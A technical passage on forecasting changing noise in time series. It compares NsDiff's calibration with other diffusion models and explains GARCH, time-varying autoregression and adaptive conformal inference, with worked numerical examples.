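Ye and colleagues scored the forecasts with CRPS, which extends absolute error to a full distribution, and with a calibration error. To compute the calibration error, they divide each forecast distribution into ten intervals of equal probability and average the absolute differences between 10% and the share of outcomes in each interval. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one whose outcomes are split equally between the two outermost intervals scores 16 percentage points. In the table, "best rival" means whichever of five other diffusion models did best on the score being compared, and TMDM is the one that Ye and colleagues use for their headline comparisons.

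| Data | CRPS, best rival | CRPS, NsDiff | Calibration error, TMDM | Calibration error, best rival | Calibration error, NsDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer station 1, hourly | 0.452 | 0.392 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Influenza-like illness | 0.967 | 0.806 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Traffic | 0.407 | 0.378 | 10.7 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Solar power | 0.293 | 0.300 | 9.3 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Artificial, standard deviation 1 to 10 | 1.100 | 1.057 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
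| Artificial, standard deviation 1 to 100 | 1.866 | 1.777 | 11.4 | 5.1 | 1.3 |

The paper reports that NsDiff lowers calibration error by up to 66% on real data. That figure is relative to TMDM on traffic data, where the older TimeGrad was much better than TMDM, and the reduction relative to TimeGrad is 21%. On the artificial series, NsDiff is clearly the best calibrated, but its CRPS is only 4% to 5% below the best rival's.

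Of the data discussed here, the artificial series come closest to a controlled change in noise. Their noise grows smoothly from start to finish, so the variance of one window is a good guide to the variance of the next, which makes them an easier test than series with a sudden jump in noise.

The variance network's forecast includes variance from the signal's own cycles as well as the noise, because its training target is the variance of the future series within a sliding window of 96 values. In the running example, the signal adds 9 to that variance. The starting distribution is therefore too wide, and the reversed steps have to remove the excess.

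Ye and colleagues tested these steps on the station 1 data. With a fixed variance of 1, the calibration error was 2.8. Using the forecast variance as if it were exactly right raised the error to 3.2, although CRPS improved from 0.452 to 0.413. The full method reduced the calibration error to 1.5. They suspect that the variance network overfits, which held-out data could help correct.

A model that forecasts values accurately can still forecast their uncertainty poorly. TimeDiff had a lower squared error than NsDiff on three of the nine real data sets, but its calibration error was between 13 and 16 on all nine, close to what a model would get if nearly all outcomes fell at the edges of its predicted distribution.

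### GARCH and time-varying autoregression

Economists were forecasting changing variance long before diffusion models existed. The standard method, GARCH, updates the variance after every observation:

next variance = ω + τ × (latest error)² + β × current variance.

Here ω, τ and β are fixed numbers estimated from past data. With ω = 0.05, τ = 0.1 and β = 0.85, the long-run variance is 0.05/(1 − 0.1 − 0.85) = 1. If the current variance is 1 and the latest error is 4, the next variance is 0.05 + 0.1 × 4² + 0.85 × 1 = 2.5. A developer can apply the formula to the errors of any one-step forecaster, including a neural network.

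GARCH suits temporary bursts of noise better than a lasting shift. If the true variance jumps from 1 to 4 and stays there, the forecast variance rises to an average of only 3, getting halfway there in about four steps. The old long-run level keeps the forecast too low until the developer re-estimates the three numbers. A 90% interval contains 59% of outcomes at first and roughly 85% later.

Kopeć, Przybyłowicz and Wiącek (2026), in *Neural Network-Based Estimation of Time-Dependent Parameters in AR(p) Processes*, use a network to let all the parameters of a simple forecaster change over time:

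y(t) = c(t) + φ(t)y(t − 1) + noise of scale b(t).

The network takes only the time t as input and outputs c, φ and b. The noise can be Gaussian or Laplace. For Laplace noise, the 90% interval for the next value extends 2.30 × b on either side of the forecast. At a standard deviation of 1, that distance is 1.63, almost the same as the 1.645 for Gaussian noise. The 99% intervals differ much more, extending 3.26 for Laplace noise and 2.58 for Gaussian, so the choice of distribution matters most for rare extremes.

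On artificial series of 100 values, the method estimated φ closely under both kinds of noise but was less accurate for the Gaussian variance. For the Laplace series, Kopeć and colleagues chose the network by comparing its estimates with the true parameters, which is not possible with real data. On real electricity prices, the Laplace version had smaller errors than the Gaussian one, but each error figure comes from a single forecast, and Kopeć and colleagues call the comparison illustrative.

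A network whose only input is time has to extrapolate the noise scale, so it cannot adjust to a regime shift until someone refits it. The prediction intervals also do not account for uncertainty in the estimated parameters, which makes them too narrow when the training series is short.

### Correcting intervals from their misses

Conformal prediction does not assume a distribution for the noise. It measures the absolute errors of a trained forecaster on separate calibration data, then extends the interval on either side of the forecast by a high quantile of those errors. With 200 calibration errors, a 90% interval uses roughly the 180th smallest. The coverage guarantee requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that their order contains no information. A regime shift violates this condition because the errors after it are systematically larger or smaller.

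Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the quantile after every outcome. Let a be the target share of misses and a(t) the working level, so that the interval at time t uses the 1 − a(t) quantile of past errors. The update is

a(t + 1) = a(t) + g(a − miss),

where miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and g is the step size. With a = 0.1 and g = 0.02, a miss lowers the working level by 0.018, which widens the next interval. A hit raises it by 0.002. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss, and the level is stable only when 10% of outcomes are misses.

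The method guarantees coverage in the long run, whatever the data do. Over T steps, the share of misses differs from a by at most

(max(a(1), 1 − a(1)) + g)/(gT).

With a(1) = 0.1 and a step size of g = 0.02, this bound is 46/T, so the guarantee is accurate to within one percentage point only after 4,600 steps. With the smaller step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, this takes 18,100 steps. A larger step size makes the intervals adapt faster, but their width also fluctuates more.

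Coverage just after a shift has no such guarantee. Suppose the standard deviation doubles and the calibration errors all come from the old regime. If every update had its expected size, coverage would rise from 59% to 68% after 10 steps and 79% after 20. To restore 90%, the working level would have to fall to 0.001, but a single miss lowers it by 0.018. The level would therefore often drop below zero, where the method gives an infinitely wide interval. Adding recent errors to the calibration set and dropping old ones solves this, but only once enough new errors have arrived. For 24-step forecasts, the first correction comes 24 steps late.

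Average coverage, like average error, can hide a regime in which the forecaster fails. If coverage is 97.5% in quiet periods, which make up 80% of the time, and 60% in noisy periods, the average is 90%.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of twelve shares, using GARCH forecasts refitted to the last 1,250 trading days. They show results for four shares on which a fixed level clearly failed, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. On these four, the adaptive method's coverage stayed within the range expected from chance. However, Gibbs and Candès averaged coverage over 500 days, which would hide a few weeks of poor coverage after a shift.

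Later work has focused on making the method react faster. Gibbs and Candès's follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), tunes the step size as data arrive. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) lists several other extensions, but notes that under arbitrary shifts the original method guarantees coverage only on average over the whole stream.

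A scale forecast can shorten the period of poor coverage. In the volatility test, Gibbs and Candès divided each error by the GARCH forecast before taking the quantile. A developer can do the same with a network's scale output. If that output doubles when the noise doubles, the divided errors keep the same distribution and the working level does not need to change. If it rises by only 50%, the interval contains about 78% of outcomes, compared with 59% if the output does not change, so the adaptive update has less to correct.
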